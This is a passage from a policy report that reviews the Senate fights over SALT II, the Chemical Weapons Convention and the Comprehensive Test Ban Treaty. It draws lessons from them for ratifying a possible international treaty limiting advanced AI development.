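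The Armed Services Committee, where Jackson had strong influence, then did more serious damage to the treaty's prospects. In December it adopted a report by Jackson, which concluded that SALT II as it stood was not in the national interest and needed major changes. The vote was 10 to 0 with seven abstentions, according to *The case for proceeding directly to SALT III*, an article by opponents of the treaty in The Christian Science Monitor in November 1980. Nunn voted against releasing the report, and some in Washington thought he was leaning towards ratification.

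Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. Daniel Southerland reported in *Delay on SALT* that Carter had hoped for a floor debate early in 1980 and a vote in early spring. Instead, on 3 January, Carter asked the Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, to "delay consideration of the SALT II treaty on the Senate floor". The White House (1980) said that day that Carter still believed ratification was in the country's interest, but that the invasion had made it inappropriate to consider the treaty "at this time". The delay had no end date and would last while he and Congress assessed Soviet actions and intentions and worked on a response.

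Charles Mohr reported in the New York Times (*Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway*, 1980) that the treaty remained on the Senate's calendar, and that Carter and Byrd both stressed it had not been withdrawn. Many later accounts nevertheless describe the delay as a withdrawal. Senate Democrats had reportedly pressed for the delay so that Republicans could not say they had forced Carter to withdraw the treaty. Baker still called the decision a victory for the treaty's opponents. He said the administration, which had always refused to tie the treaty to Soviet foreign policy, had now "embraced linkage in a lavish way".

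### Whether Carter ever had 67 votes

Caldwell believes the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in the middle or second half of August. But Rowny says in an oral history that the treaty had only about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water" for several months before the invasion. He says it needed 66 votes, though the correct number was 67.

Both could be right, since Caldwell is talking about August and Rowny mainly about the end of the year. Time's report on the summer hearings partly supports Caldwell. It found that the treaty's chances had improved and that opponents had mostly failed to damage the case for it. But an August vote was never a practical possibility. In May, Byrd had put off the floor debate until at least September, and the Foreign Relations Committee did not finish its work until November. To win in August, Carter would have had to agree to the extra spending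 Nunn wanted months earlier than he did, and the Senate would have had to move faster.

Rowny had resigned over the treaty, testified against it and gone on to advise Ronald Reagan, so he was not a neutral source, but his figure is plausible. It is only five votes above Cranston's count in April, and Mohr reported that informal polls of uncommitted senators had shown a serious risk of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. Slocombe, who was on the other side of the debate, remembers that in late 1979 Carter was "cautiously optimistic" about reaching 67 votes. Oyos judges that the outcome was too close to call when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

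The disagreement is largely about the undecided senators, especially the 19 who wrote to Carter in December. If none of them was among Rowny's 55, Carter needed 12 of the 19. They were asking for talks and improvements, so he still had something to offer them. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported arms control, expected him to win the last votes by accepting a few amendments that Moscow could tolerate. Kreps and colleagues go further and say Carter came close to success. The evidence for that is thinner, because Nunn never publicly committed himself and the letter showed that higher spending had not satisfied the group.

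After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Mohr found wide agreement that the Senate would reject SALT II if it took up the treaty early in 1980. The United States could build more weapons to make up for a treaty's limits, but doing so would not persuade senators that the Soviet Union would behave well after signing it.

### Seven years of observing an unratified treaty

Because Carter had only asked for a delay, the United States had still not ruled out ratifying the treaty it had signed. Under international law, both countries therefore had to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. In 1980 Carter went further and announced that the United States would comply with the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Brezhnev made a similar promise.

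Reagan had opposed SALT II as a candidate, but as president he kept to this arrangement. In May 1982 he said he would do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, he accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985, yet extended the policy in June 1985. He ended it on 26 May 1986, saying that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. Slocombe concludes that the two governments complied with most of the treaty's provisions.

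The Federation of American Scientists had predicted in early 1979 that both countries would observe SALT II even if the Senate did not approve it. They were already observing the unratified Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and SALT II also prohibited very little that either country wanted to do. A strict AI treaty would be harder to maintain without Senate approval. A president can keep the country's missiles and bombers below a ceiling, but would probably need a new law to impose one on private companies.

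The United States broke the SALT II limits on 28 November 1986, when it equipped one more B-52 bomber to carry cruise missiles. By then the two countries had kept to most of the treaty for more than seven years, including almost 11 months after it would have expired. In December, 57 senators signed a letter urging Reagan to return to the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *57 Senators Urge Reagan to Return to Limits of SALT II*. The 47 Democrats and ten Republicans were a majority of the Senate, but ten short of the 67 votes that Carter had needed.

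## The Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997: a treaty that let inspectors into private companies

President George H. W. Bush signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, a week before he left office. It forbids countries to make, hold or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy the ones they have. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, sent it to the Senate that November, but the Republicans won control of the chamber a year later. In September 1996 Clinton's administration called off a floor vote after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty.

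The Senate finally consented to the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 to 26, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* (1997). All 45 Democrats voted yes. Clinton also needed 22 of the 55 Republicans and got 29.

The test ban and SALT II limited what governments did with their own weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also regulated commercial industry, because many ordinary chemicals can be turned into poison gas in a step or two. Companies had to report what they made, and some had to let foreign inspectors in. In this respect, it is closer to a limit on AI development than any other arms control treaty.

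### What companies had to report

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how close they are to weapons and how much commercial use they have. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, described the rules and their reach at a hearing on 15 April, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997):

| Chemicals | Who has to report | Americans affected |
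|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their direct ingredients, with little or no commercial use | Producers and users | 11 facilities |
| Schedule 2: direct ingredients with limited commercial use | Producers and users, mostly above 1 ton | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3: indirect ingredients with wide commercial use | Producers, importers and exporters above 30 tons | About 100 facilities |
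| Other organic chemicals | Producers above 200 tons, or 30 tons for some types | Up to 1,800 companies |

For the last and largest group, reporting meant filling out a three-page form with the plant's location and a rough range for its output. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would run the system, expected routine inspections at about 40 American commercial sites a year.

Any member country could also ask for a challenge inspection of a site it suspected, whether or not the owner had declared it. The convention's Executive Council could stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The requesting country did not have to name the exact site until 12 hours before the inspectors reached the United States.

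### Why the chemical industry supported it

The main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had about 190 member companies. Its president, Fred Webber, told the committee that the industry had worked on the convention for about 20 years, helped draft the inspection rules and tested them in its own plants. The day before the hearing, his board signed a letter urging Lott, the Republican majority leader, to support the treaty. The signers included executives of Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Exxon Chemical. The associations for pharmaceutical companies and for makers of synthetic organic chemicals also asked for approval, according to the Congressional Record.

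The companies had little to lose, because they did not make chemical weapons and the United States already had what Webber called the toughest export controls in the world. The convention would hold foreign competitors to rules that American firms already followed. It would also help the industry show that it was keeping its products away from weapons makers.

Staying out of the convention, however, would cost American chemical companies sales. The convention restricts trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that have not joined, a penalty that American negotiators had insisted on under Reagan and Bush. More than 70 countries had already ratified it, and it would take effect on 29 April whatever the Senate did. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, warned that the companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

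The size of this loss was in dispute. The association first put it at $600 million a year in exports. At the hearing, Webber corrected this to between $500 million and $600 million in imports and exports combined. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the committee, said that the association had given an upper limit of $227 million in March, and that one pesticide sold mostly to countries outside the convention made up more than half of that. Webber did not have the figures to answer him. Even the original $600 million was only about 1 percent of the industry's exports, so the trade penalty probably motivated companies less than Clinton's speech suggested.

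Senators did not expect this support. One industry executive said they acted surprised every time he came to sell them the treaty (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*). The surprise made the endorsement more useful. The companies that would have to admit the inspectors could reassure senators about the burden on business, much as Henry Jackson could reassure them about military risks.

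Opponents tried to discredit the endorsement. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* linked the association's support to the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called similar charges before the committee shameful. Helms made a stronger point, that the association spoke for fewer than 200 companies while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, had told the committee that big companies get along well with big government and regulation helps them by keeping smaller rivals out.

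A small group of firms objected, and several of them had misread the treaty. Sterling Chemicals wrote that preparing for a single inspection would cost it at least $200,000 to $300,000, although another of its executives had just signed the association's letter. An oil refiner, Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, expected to pay up to $500,000 a year. Biden pointed out that the convention exempted oil refineries, and that another hostile witness, who owned a plastic pipe company, would never face an inspection. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the National Federation of Independent Business had found its members "will not be affected".

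### Verification and rogue states

Helms summed up the case against the convention when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee opened its final hearings on 8 April. He said that the treaty left out too many countries, that nobody could verify it, that it violated the Constitution, and that "it will not work". Rumsfeld and two other former Republican defense secretaries, James Schlesinger and Caspar Weinberger, testified against it that morning, and a fourth, Dick Cheney, sent a letter opposing it.

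They argued that the countries most likely to use poison gas would stay out or cheat. Libya, Syria, Iraq and North Korea had not signed. Iran had, but a chemical weapons programme is easy to hide. James Woolsey, Clinton's former CIA director, had told the committee in 1994 that he could not promise high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones. Schlesinger doubted that governments would act even on clear evidence. Iraq had signed an earlier ban on using poison gas but gassed its Kurdish population in the 1980s, and at a conference in Paris in 1989 most countries were reluctant even to name Iraq.

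Opponents also thought that two articles of the convention would spread chemical weapons. Article X provides for helping members defend themselves against a chemical attack, and Article XI encourages trade in chemicals for peaceful uses. Cheney feared that Iran could use the articles to demand equipment and technology with military value.

Albright replied that nobody refuses to outlaw drug smuggling because some people will smuggle drugs. Iran and Libya could legally build up their stockpiles without the convention, while under it members would have to comply or face sanctions, and countries outside would face trade restrictions. The military largely agreed with her. Every former chairman of the Joint Chiefs since the Carter administration had endorsed the convention. The serving chairman, General John Shalikashvili, also supported it, though he acknowledged in testimony quoted in the Congressional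 Record (1996) that no treaty could be completely verifiable.

Albright's strongest argument was that the United States was giving up nothing it wanted to keep, because it was already destroying most of its chemical weapons under a 1985 law. "This treaty is about other people's weapons, not our own," she said. A country that cheated would therefore gain no advantage it would not have had without the treaty. Opponents were right that inspectors would miss some violations, but that objection is much weaker when the United States would disarm with or without the treaty. The existing plan to disarm also helps explain why the treaty came with so little extra military spending. Albright mentioned a request for almost $225 million over six years to protect troops against chemical and biological attack, far less than senators demanded over SALT II.

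### What Helms got for allowing a vote

Helms could keep the treaty in his committee indefinitely. On 29 January 1997 he wrote to Lott that other Republican priorities should come first. Lippman (1997), in *Helms to Delay Vote On Chemical Arms Pact*, reported that these included reform of the United Nations and a reorganisation of the State Department, which had little to do with chemical weapons.

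On 17 April the Senate set the terms for moving the treaty from committee to the floor. The next day the administration announced that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the U.S. Information Agency would merge into the State Department. The Agency for International Development would stay separate, but its head would report to the secretary of state. According to Government Executive's *State to Swallow USIA, ACDA* (1997), Helms had said he would block the treaty unless the administration found a way to overhaul these agencies.

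Clinton denied making a trade. "There was no linkage," he told reporters, adding that Helms had come to discuss the plan with him the year before (The White House, *Remarks by the President in Press Availability*, 1997). The timing makes his denial hard to believe, although he may have been willing to reorganise the agencies anyway.

Helms still voted against the treaty. The reorganisation was a concession to him in exchange for letting other senators vote on it. A president who counts only the 67 votes needed for a treaty could overlook that a committee chairman or majority leader who opposes it may also want a concession before allowing a vote.

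### Twenty-eight conditions and a letter to Lott

The convention forbids countries to attach reservations. The Senate objected to this rule in its resolution of ratification, and put its demands into conditions that bound only the American government. The U.S. Senate (1997) adopted 28 of them, which Biden, Helms and the administration had negotiated beforehand. Several answered the opponents' main complaints:

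- The president had to certify that the convention would not weaken the export controls of the Australia Group, an informal club of about 30 countries that restrict sales of ingredients for chemical and biological weapons.
- The United States would give certain countries, including those it barred from military and economic aid, nothing under Article X except medical antidotes and treatment.
- The administration had to brief Congress on compliance at least four times a year.
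- American troops could keep using tear gas in several kinds of peacekeeping operation, which Schlesinger had asked for.
- The United States would pay no more than $25 million a year towards the inspecting organisation's regular costs, with adjustments for inflation, unless Congress agreed.

In another of the 28 conditions, the Senate declared that it would consider agreements to reduce American armaments in a militarily significant way only as treaties. If senators regarded advanced AI as an armament, this would matter to a president who wanted to pass an AI agreement by simple majorities in both houses. But the declaration only states an intention, and a later Senate could ignore it.

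Helms's draft had five further conditions that the administration would not accept. One would have delayed ratification until Russia ratified, and another until Iran, Iraq, Syria, Libya, North Korea and China had joined. A third required the president to certify that the United States could detect violations with high confidence. A fourth required other members to drop Article X and rewrite Article XI. The fifth barred inspectors from China and from states that sponsored terrorism, although Reinsch had told the committee that the United States could already reject any inspector it found unsuitable. Any one of the first four would probably have kept the United States out of the convention when it took effect. The Senate struck all five on the floor. Removing a condition took only a simple majority, so Clinton could win these votes with the Democrats and a handful of Republicans.

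Lott had still not said how he would vote. On Sunday 20 April he told the administration he was worried that other countries would abuse Articles X and XI despite the conditions. Clinton (1997) answered on the day of the vote in *Clinton Letter to Trent Lott on Chemical Weapons*. He wrote that if any member used the two articles to spread chemical weapons, undermine the Australia Group or compromise American protective equipment, he would regard this as an extraordinary event and "be prepared to withdraw from the treaty". Lott then announced his support on the floor, calling the letter an "unprecedented" and "ironclad commitment", according to the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*.

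The convention already allowed a member to withdraw over extraordinary events, and Clinton promised Lott only that he would be prepared to withdraw, after consulting Congress. The promise mainly gave Lott a public reason to vote yes. We do not know how many Republicans followed Lott, their leader, but the treaty got 74 votes and could have lost seven and still passed. Two years later, Lott and Helms both opposed the nuclear test ban.

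### Search warrants and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment protects people and companies against unreasonable searches. The convention lets each country carry out inspections according to its own constitution, and Reinsch expected most firms to agree to them. If a firm refused, the Senate required an administrative warrant for a routine inspection of a declared plant and a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. An administrative warrant is fairly easy to get, since the U.S. Code requires a judge to issue one promptly if the government submits an affidavit that meets a list of requirements. For a criminal warrant, the government has to show probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime.

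The second rule could stop an inspection. Kathleen Bailey, a former official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pointed out that a country requesting a challenge inspection did not have to supply evidence that would satisfy an American judge. With only 12 hours' notice of the exact site, the US government might not have time to find its own evidence. She warned that other countries would follow the American example and refuse inspections too. The Senate, including members who had complained that the treaty was unverifiable, nevertheless wrote the requirement into its conditions and so made American sites harder to verify. Congress later put the requirement into Title 22 of the U.S. Code.

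Trade secrets worried companies more. Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm, feared that a visitor could learn its methods from how it arranged its equipment and what temperatures it used. The convention provided for facility agreements, negotiated in advance, that set out what inspectors could see on routine inspections. It also allowed "managed access" during challenge inspections, in which American officials would escort the inspectors and keep them away from anything irrelevant to the alleged violation. Since inspectors at a commercial plant were mainly checking that it was not making Schedule 1 chemicals, the owner could hide a good deal from them.

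Bailey thought this was not enough. In trial inspections at two chemical plants, government scientists took soil and water samples from outside the buildings. At one, they could still detect a chemical three weeks after production of a batch had ended. At the other, they identified the product and some details of how the company made it. A spy posing as an inspector, she said, could collect a sample with a handkerchief or a fake ballpoint pen. Reinsch repeated that officials would control access, but that did not really answer her point about samples taken outdoors.

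The Senate added conditions that gave companies some protection. Samples collected in the United States could not go to foreign laboratories. If an inspector deliberately leaked a company's secrets and caused it losses, the inspecting organisation would have to waive the inspector's legal immunity or settle the matter to the company's satisfaction. Otherwise the United States would withhold half its regular contribution to the organisation. These conditions could deter official misuse of samples and punish discovered leaks, but they could do little to stop an inspector from secretly taking a sample in a pen.

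### Eighteen months without a law

Clinton accepted all 28 conditions (*Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton, 1997) and ratified the treaty in time for the United States to be a founding member. But the government could not make companies file declarations or admit inspectors until both houses of Congress passed a law. More than a year after ratification, the United States was still in "technical non-compliance", according to *CWC Implementing Legislation Passed by Senate; Future Uncertain* (Leklem, 1998).

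Hardly anyone opposed the chemical weapons law itself, and the chemical industry had asked for it. But Congress attached it to a bill imposing sanctions over missile sales to Iran, and Clinton had promised to veto that bill. The combined bill passed by 392 votes to 22 in the House and 90 to 4 in the Senate, according to Arms Control Today's *Clinton Vetoes Sanctions Bill; Sets, Imposes New Sanctions on Russia*. Clinton vetoed it in June 1998 and asked Congress in his veto message to pass the chemical weapons law separately (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Clinton, 1998).

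Congress did not pass the law implementing the convention until October 1998, almost 18 months after the convention took effect, when it included the law in a huge spending act. The same act contained the reorganisation of foreign policy agencies that Helms had wanted, as the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress* describes. An AI treaty would run the same risk of delay, and the delay would matter more. American chemical plants were not making weapons while Congress delayed, but AI companies could go on training larger models until a law stopped them.

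### How far AI companies resemble chemical companies

An AI treaty would raise many of the same practical problems. Advanced AI, like many chemicals, has both civilian and dangerous uses, and private firms make most of it. MIRI's draft also relies on inspectors and declared facilities, and senators would very likely ask for warrants again. If an AI company refused a challenge inspection, the government would have to show a judge probable cause within the draft's 24-hour deadline, perhaps using intelligence it did not want to reveal.

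They might also want a say when the rules were tightened. In 1997 the Senate required the president to report on the likely effect on American industry whenever another country or the inspecting organisation proposed adding a chemical to the schedules. A proposal to lower the ceiling on AI training could prompt a demand for a similar report.

Trade secrets would be harder to protect under an AI agreement. A chemical company could cover its equipment and still prove that it was not making nerve gas. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors, including Chinese officials, would have to review the code and data for a medium-sized training run before approving it, and these are among the things an AI company most wants to keep from its competitors.

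The largest difference is what the companies would lose. The strictest limits in 1997 applied to chemicals with little or no commercial use, at 11 facilities nationwide. That December, Clinton certified in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting a Certification Required by the Ratification Resolution* (1997) that those limits were not significantly harming American chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, by contrast, would stop the leading AI companies from training successors to the models they sell. The nearest equivalent in 1997 would have been a treaty that barred Dow and DuPont from developing new chemicals.

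AI companies would also face no penalty if the Senate rejected a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention was about to take effect without the United States, which gave senators a deadline and gave American chemical makers a reason to support joining, since members would restrict trade with companies in countries that stayed out. A treaty to restrain AI needs the United States from the start. If the Senate voted it down, there would probably be no treaty, and so no members to restrict trade with American companies. Whatever position AI companies take on a particular text, a president could not count on them to reassure doubtful Republicans as the chemical makers did.

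## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999: rejection by 51 votes to 48

Republicans still controlled the Senate in October 1999, with Trent Lott as majority leader and Jesse Helms as chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Two and a half years earlier, they had allowed a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Lott had supported it. This time the Senate voted down a treaty that would have banned all nuclear tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, it was the first security treaty the Senate had rejected since the Treaty of Versailles.

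### What the treaty banned

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It covers the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed, applies to explosions of any size and has no end date. To catch violations, it provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world and for on-site inspections.

The treaty takes effect only when all 44 listed countries have ratified it. *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, Cohen's article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that these countries helped negotiate the treaty and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. *A Closer Look* (Kuchta, 2001) describes them as countries thought able to build at least a crude bomb. The United States is on the list, so the treaty cannot take effect anywhere without its ratification.

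Any of the other 43 countries whose ratification is required can also keep the treaty from taking effect. India objected to the text in 1996 and stopped the negotiating conference in Geneva from adopting it, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which approved it that September.

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the test ban could not take effect without US ratification. This weakened Clinton's position in the Senate, because senators had no deadline for acting on the treaty.

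### Two years without a hearing in Helms's committee

Clinton was the first world leader to sign the treaty, on 24 September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. In January 1998 Helms wrote to him that the Foreign Relations Committee would hold no hearings on it until Clinton had submitted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and an agreement changing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A subcommittee of the Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing on the test ban that March, but it had no power to send the treaty to the floor.

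The administration did little to force the issue. According to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, officials hoped Russia would ratify START II, a treaty on long-range weapons, so they could send Helms the missile defence changes he wanted. The Russian parliament did not ratify it. In the first half of 1999, Clinton's impeachment trial, the war over Kosovo and charges of spying at the nuclear weapons laboratories took up most of Washington's attention.

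Democrats in the Senate then started their own campaign. On 20 July, all 45 signed a letter asking for hearings and a vote. Helms replied to Byron Dorgan, the North Dakota Democrat who led the campaign, by suggesting that he ask Clinton to send the Senate the Kyoto Protocol. On 8 September, Dorgan threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until it took up the treaty. He said he would plant himself on the floor "like a potted plant" (Bower 2008, *An Invitation to Struggle*).

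### The votes that supporters did not notice

Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, had been working against the treaty since the spring. He and a few colleagues approached like-minded Republicans privately and avoided anyone who might reveal what they were doing. They then lobbied senators who were leaning against the treaty, giving them briefing books and arranging meetings and calls with former officials and weapons scientists. James Schlesinger, who had run the Defense and Energy Departments, helped.

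Kyl later said that he had 34 votes by 14 September, which was enough to defeat the treaty. By the end of the month, 42 of the 55 Republicans had promised to vote no. (This count includes Bob Smith of New Hampshire, who had left the party that summer but still voted with it on the treaty.)

Supporters knew nothing of this. *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999) reports that they believed 20 to 25 senators were undecided and that they needed about 15 of them. Daryl Kimball ran a coalition of groups that campaigned for the treaty. On 22 September, Democratic leaders met Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, and judged the risk that Lott would call a quick vote to be low. They planned to propose a non-binding resolution asking for hearings and a vote by the end of March 2000.

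A week later Lott offered the Democrats a vote on 7 October, after ten hours of debate. They held out for more time, and on 1 October accepted a vote as early as 12 October, after up to 18 hours of debate. The agreement bypassed Helms's committee and allowed each party's leader only one amendment to the resolution of ratification.

The treaty's supporters accepted a vote because they had been demanding one all summer and would have looked foolish refusing it. They also expected that if the treaty did not come up in 1999, the next year's elections would delay it until mid-2001 or later. Joseph Biden said that if the treaty was going to die, it was better for the world to know who had killed it. Supporters also still thought they could win over moderate Republicans. John Isaacs, a lobbyist for arms control, admitted on 14 October, the day after the defeat, that nobody on his side had expected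 to lose senators like Richard Lugar, John Warner and Pete Domenici (Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*).

Senate committees held three days of hearings, from 5 to 7 October, and only one of those days was in the Foreign Relations Committee. By the White House's count, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had received 23 days of hearings and nine days on the Senate floor.

### Why the Senate could not postpone the vote

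Within days, both sides could see that the treaty would lose. Many Republicans who opposed it did not want to reject it in public, because of the effect abroad. Lott was willing to postpone the vote if Clinton asked him to and if Clinton promised not to bring the treaty back before leaving office.

Clinton made the request in writing on 11 October but refused to make the promise. Kimball gives two reasons for Clinton's refusal. Events abroad might have made ratification urgent before Clinton left office, and the promise might have weakened the legal basis for the United States to keep observing a treaty it had signed.

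The next day, 62 senators asked Lott and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, to leave the treaty to the next Congress. The Congressional Record's *Letter signed by 62 Senators requesting a delay on consideration* (1999) names Warner and Lugar as opponents of the treaty and Biden as a supporter, so the request came from both sides. Daschle offered a promise not to seek a vote before 2001 unless something extraordinary happened, and Lott tentatively accepted.

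But the Senate had scheduled the vote by unanimous consent, a procedure in which all 100 senators agree to set aside the usual rules. Changing the schedule also required unanimous consent, so any one senator could block a delay. Helms, Kyl, Smith and two other Republicans told Lott they would object. Smith argued on the floor that a delay would let the White House claim it had saved the treaty. "There is no conservative victory in that," he said.

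The Democrats' last way to delay the treaty vote without a Republican leader's permission was to defeat the motion to return to the treaty on 13 October. The motion needed a simple majority to pass. Twenty-four Republicans had signed the letter asking for a delay, and if five of them had joined the 45 Democrats, the motion would have failed on a tie. None did, and it passed 55 to 45. Even the Republicans who supported the treaty voted with Lott, who had made the vote a test of party loyalty.

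That evening the treaty received 48 votes, 19 short of the 67 it needed. The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) lists 51 senators as voting against it. Robert Byrd, a Democrat who objected to the hurried procedure, answered "present". The four Republicans who voted yes were John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Arlen Specter.

### Whether the arsenal would stay reliable

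The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. It maintained its arsenal through a programme called stockpile stewardship, which cost $4.5 billion a year. Technicians took apart a sample of warheads every year to look for faults, and they replaced ageing parts. Scientists studied the weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Some of the programme's most advanced equipment would not be ready for about ten years.

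Opponents relied heavily on a 1987 report from the Livermore weapons laboratory. It found that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed further tests, after entering service, to resolve problems. In three quarters of those cases, testing had revealed the problem. Spring (1999), an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, added in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* that scientists did not fully understand how plutonium aged. By 2000 the United States would also have only nine types of warhead, down from 30 in 1985, so a fault in one type would affect more of the arsenal. Spring concluded that the treaty would eventually leave the country with no nuclear weapons it could trust.

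Supporters had a newer study from 1996, in which the three weapons laboratories reviewed about 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1 percent of them. All but one of those tests involved weapons that entered service before 1970 and had since been retired. The physicist Richard Garwin told the Foreign Relations Committee that workers could rebuild old warheads to their original specifications as often as necessary.

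The two studies counted different things, since one design can have many defects. The 1996 study was the better guide to the weapons the country still had in 1999, and it suggested that inspections found nearly all the faults. But it could not show how the weapons would hold up over many decades. Their average age in 1999 was only 14 years, according to *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* (Owens, 1999).

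The directors of the three laboratories, who could have reassured senators, told the Armed Services Committee on 7 October that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee success. They had earlier said publicly that they were confident in the stewardship programme. When the Michigan Democrat Carl Levin pressed them, they said they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the programme and adopted Clinton's safeguards. They repeated in a joint letter the next day that they were confident but could offer no guarantee.

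By then the floor debate had begun, and opponents were quoting the laboratories' doubts. *What Went Wrong* suggests that the laboratories stressed the difficulties partly to protect their budgets. They may have, but the treaty was permanent, and no careful scientist could have guaranteed that the weapons would remain reliable forever.

An AI treaty with no end date would raise a similar problem. Senators would ask scientists whether the United States could stay secure under it for decades. Scientists who answered honestly would express doubts, and the treaty's opponents would quote them.

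### The former defence secretaries and Lugar

Six former defence secretaries also wrote to the Senate's leaders to oppose the treaty: James Schlesinger, Dick Cheney, Frank Carlucci, Caspar Weinberger, Donald Rumsfeld and Melvin Laird. They argued that confidence in American weapons would inevitably decline without tests, and that a permanent ban on even the smallest tests was incompatible with the country's "vital security interests".

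Their letter was influential, but it probably did not decide the vote. Schlesinger, Cheney, Weinberger and Rumsfeld had also opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and 29 Republicans had voted for that treaty anyway. The test ban had prominent supporters too, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, four former chairmen and 32 Nobel laureates in physics.

In 1999 doubtful Republicans also lacked a trusted colleague who would tell them the treaty was safe. Bower credits Lugar, an Indiana Republican who had long supported arms control, with winning over undecided senators on the chemical weapons treaty. Lugar would have been the natural endorser for the test ban too, but he announced that he would vote no. He thought the treaty fell below the standard of earlier ones and complained that the Senate had squeezed a process of many months into a few days. Opponents wrote that he had given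 the treaty the "kiss-of-death" in a text printed in the Congressional Record on 12 October.

### Whether a country could hide a small test

Opponents also argued that other countries could cheat. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity, a method called decoupling. Less of the shock then passes into the surrounding rock, so distant instruments record a smaller event. Clinton's defence secretary admitted that the United States would not detect every test a country tried to hide.

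The treaty's monitoring network was mostly still a plan. Cohen notes that its operators had certified no stations by the time of the vote, and that it was unclear whether the network would detect explosions below one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT). The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was about 15 kilotons.

Supporters replied that tests small enough to escape detection would be too small to matter. A test below a few hundred tons does not show whether a two-stage thermonuclear weapon, the main type in modern arsenals, will work properly. A 1995 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found little to learn from the very smallest tests. Paul Robinson, who directed the Sandia laboratory, disagreed in part, testifying that tests below one kiloton could be useful for certain designs and that monitors would probably never be able to identify them all.

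Both sides had a valid argument. Hidden tests would not have given a new nuclear power a reliable thermonuclear bomb, but an experienced nuclear power might have learned something from them while the United States kept strictly to the ban.

By 2021 the network had more than 300 facilities and had detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. But North Korea announced those tests, so detecting them is little evidence that the network would catch a test that a country had tried to muffle.

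Supporters of an AI treaty could also argue that any training run small enough to hide would be too small to matter, but that argument would weaken as algorithms improved.

### Why the safeguards won so few Republicans

Clinton had announced six safeguards in August 1995, when he decided to seek a ban on tests of every size. Four repeated Kennedy's promises on laboratories, readiness to test, monitoring and intelligence. Clinton offered the stewardship programme in place of Kennedy's promise of underground tests. The last, Safeguard F, was new. Under it, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test an essential type of weapon if the defence and energy secretaries could no longer certify it.

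By 1999 these promises were four years old and the administration was already paying for the programme. Republicans who wanted money for the laboratories did not have to vote for the treaty to get it. A new offer might have won a few of them, but the White House did not find out what they wanted. *What Went Wrong* reports that there was no negotiation over the safeguards or other conditions, unlike in earlier arms control debates. The limit of one amendment for each party also ruled out a long list like the 28 conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Daschle used the Democrats' amendment to add the six safeguards to the resolution of ratification.

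Some opponents did not believe the promise to withdraw. Spring pointed out that the United States almost never left arms control treaties, even when it had good reason to. It had stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after discovering a Soviet radar that violated it, and after the Soviet Union ceased to exist. His argument was reasonable in 1999, but President George W. Bush withdrew from that treaty in 2002.

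Specter and Jeffords had already urged the Senate in July to take up the treaty, so the safeguards can have won over at most two other Republicans.

### Partisanship, poor management or real doubts

Many of the treaty's supporters blamed hatred of Clinton for its defeat. The Senate had acquitted him in his impeachment trial eight months earlier. Isaacs called the debate at least "three parts politics for every one part substance". Kimball thought the vote might have had more to do with the Monica Lewinsky scandal than with nuclear testing. Smith's remark about a conservative victory supports this view, and so does the party-line vote to go ahead even though 62 senators had asked for a delay.

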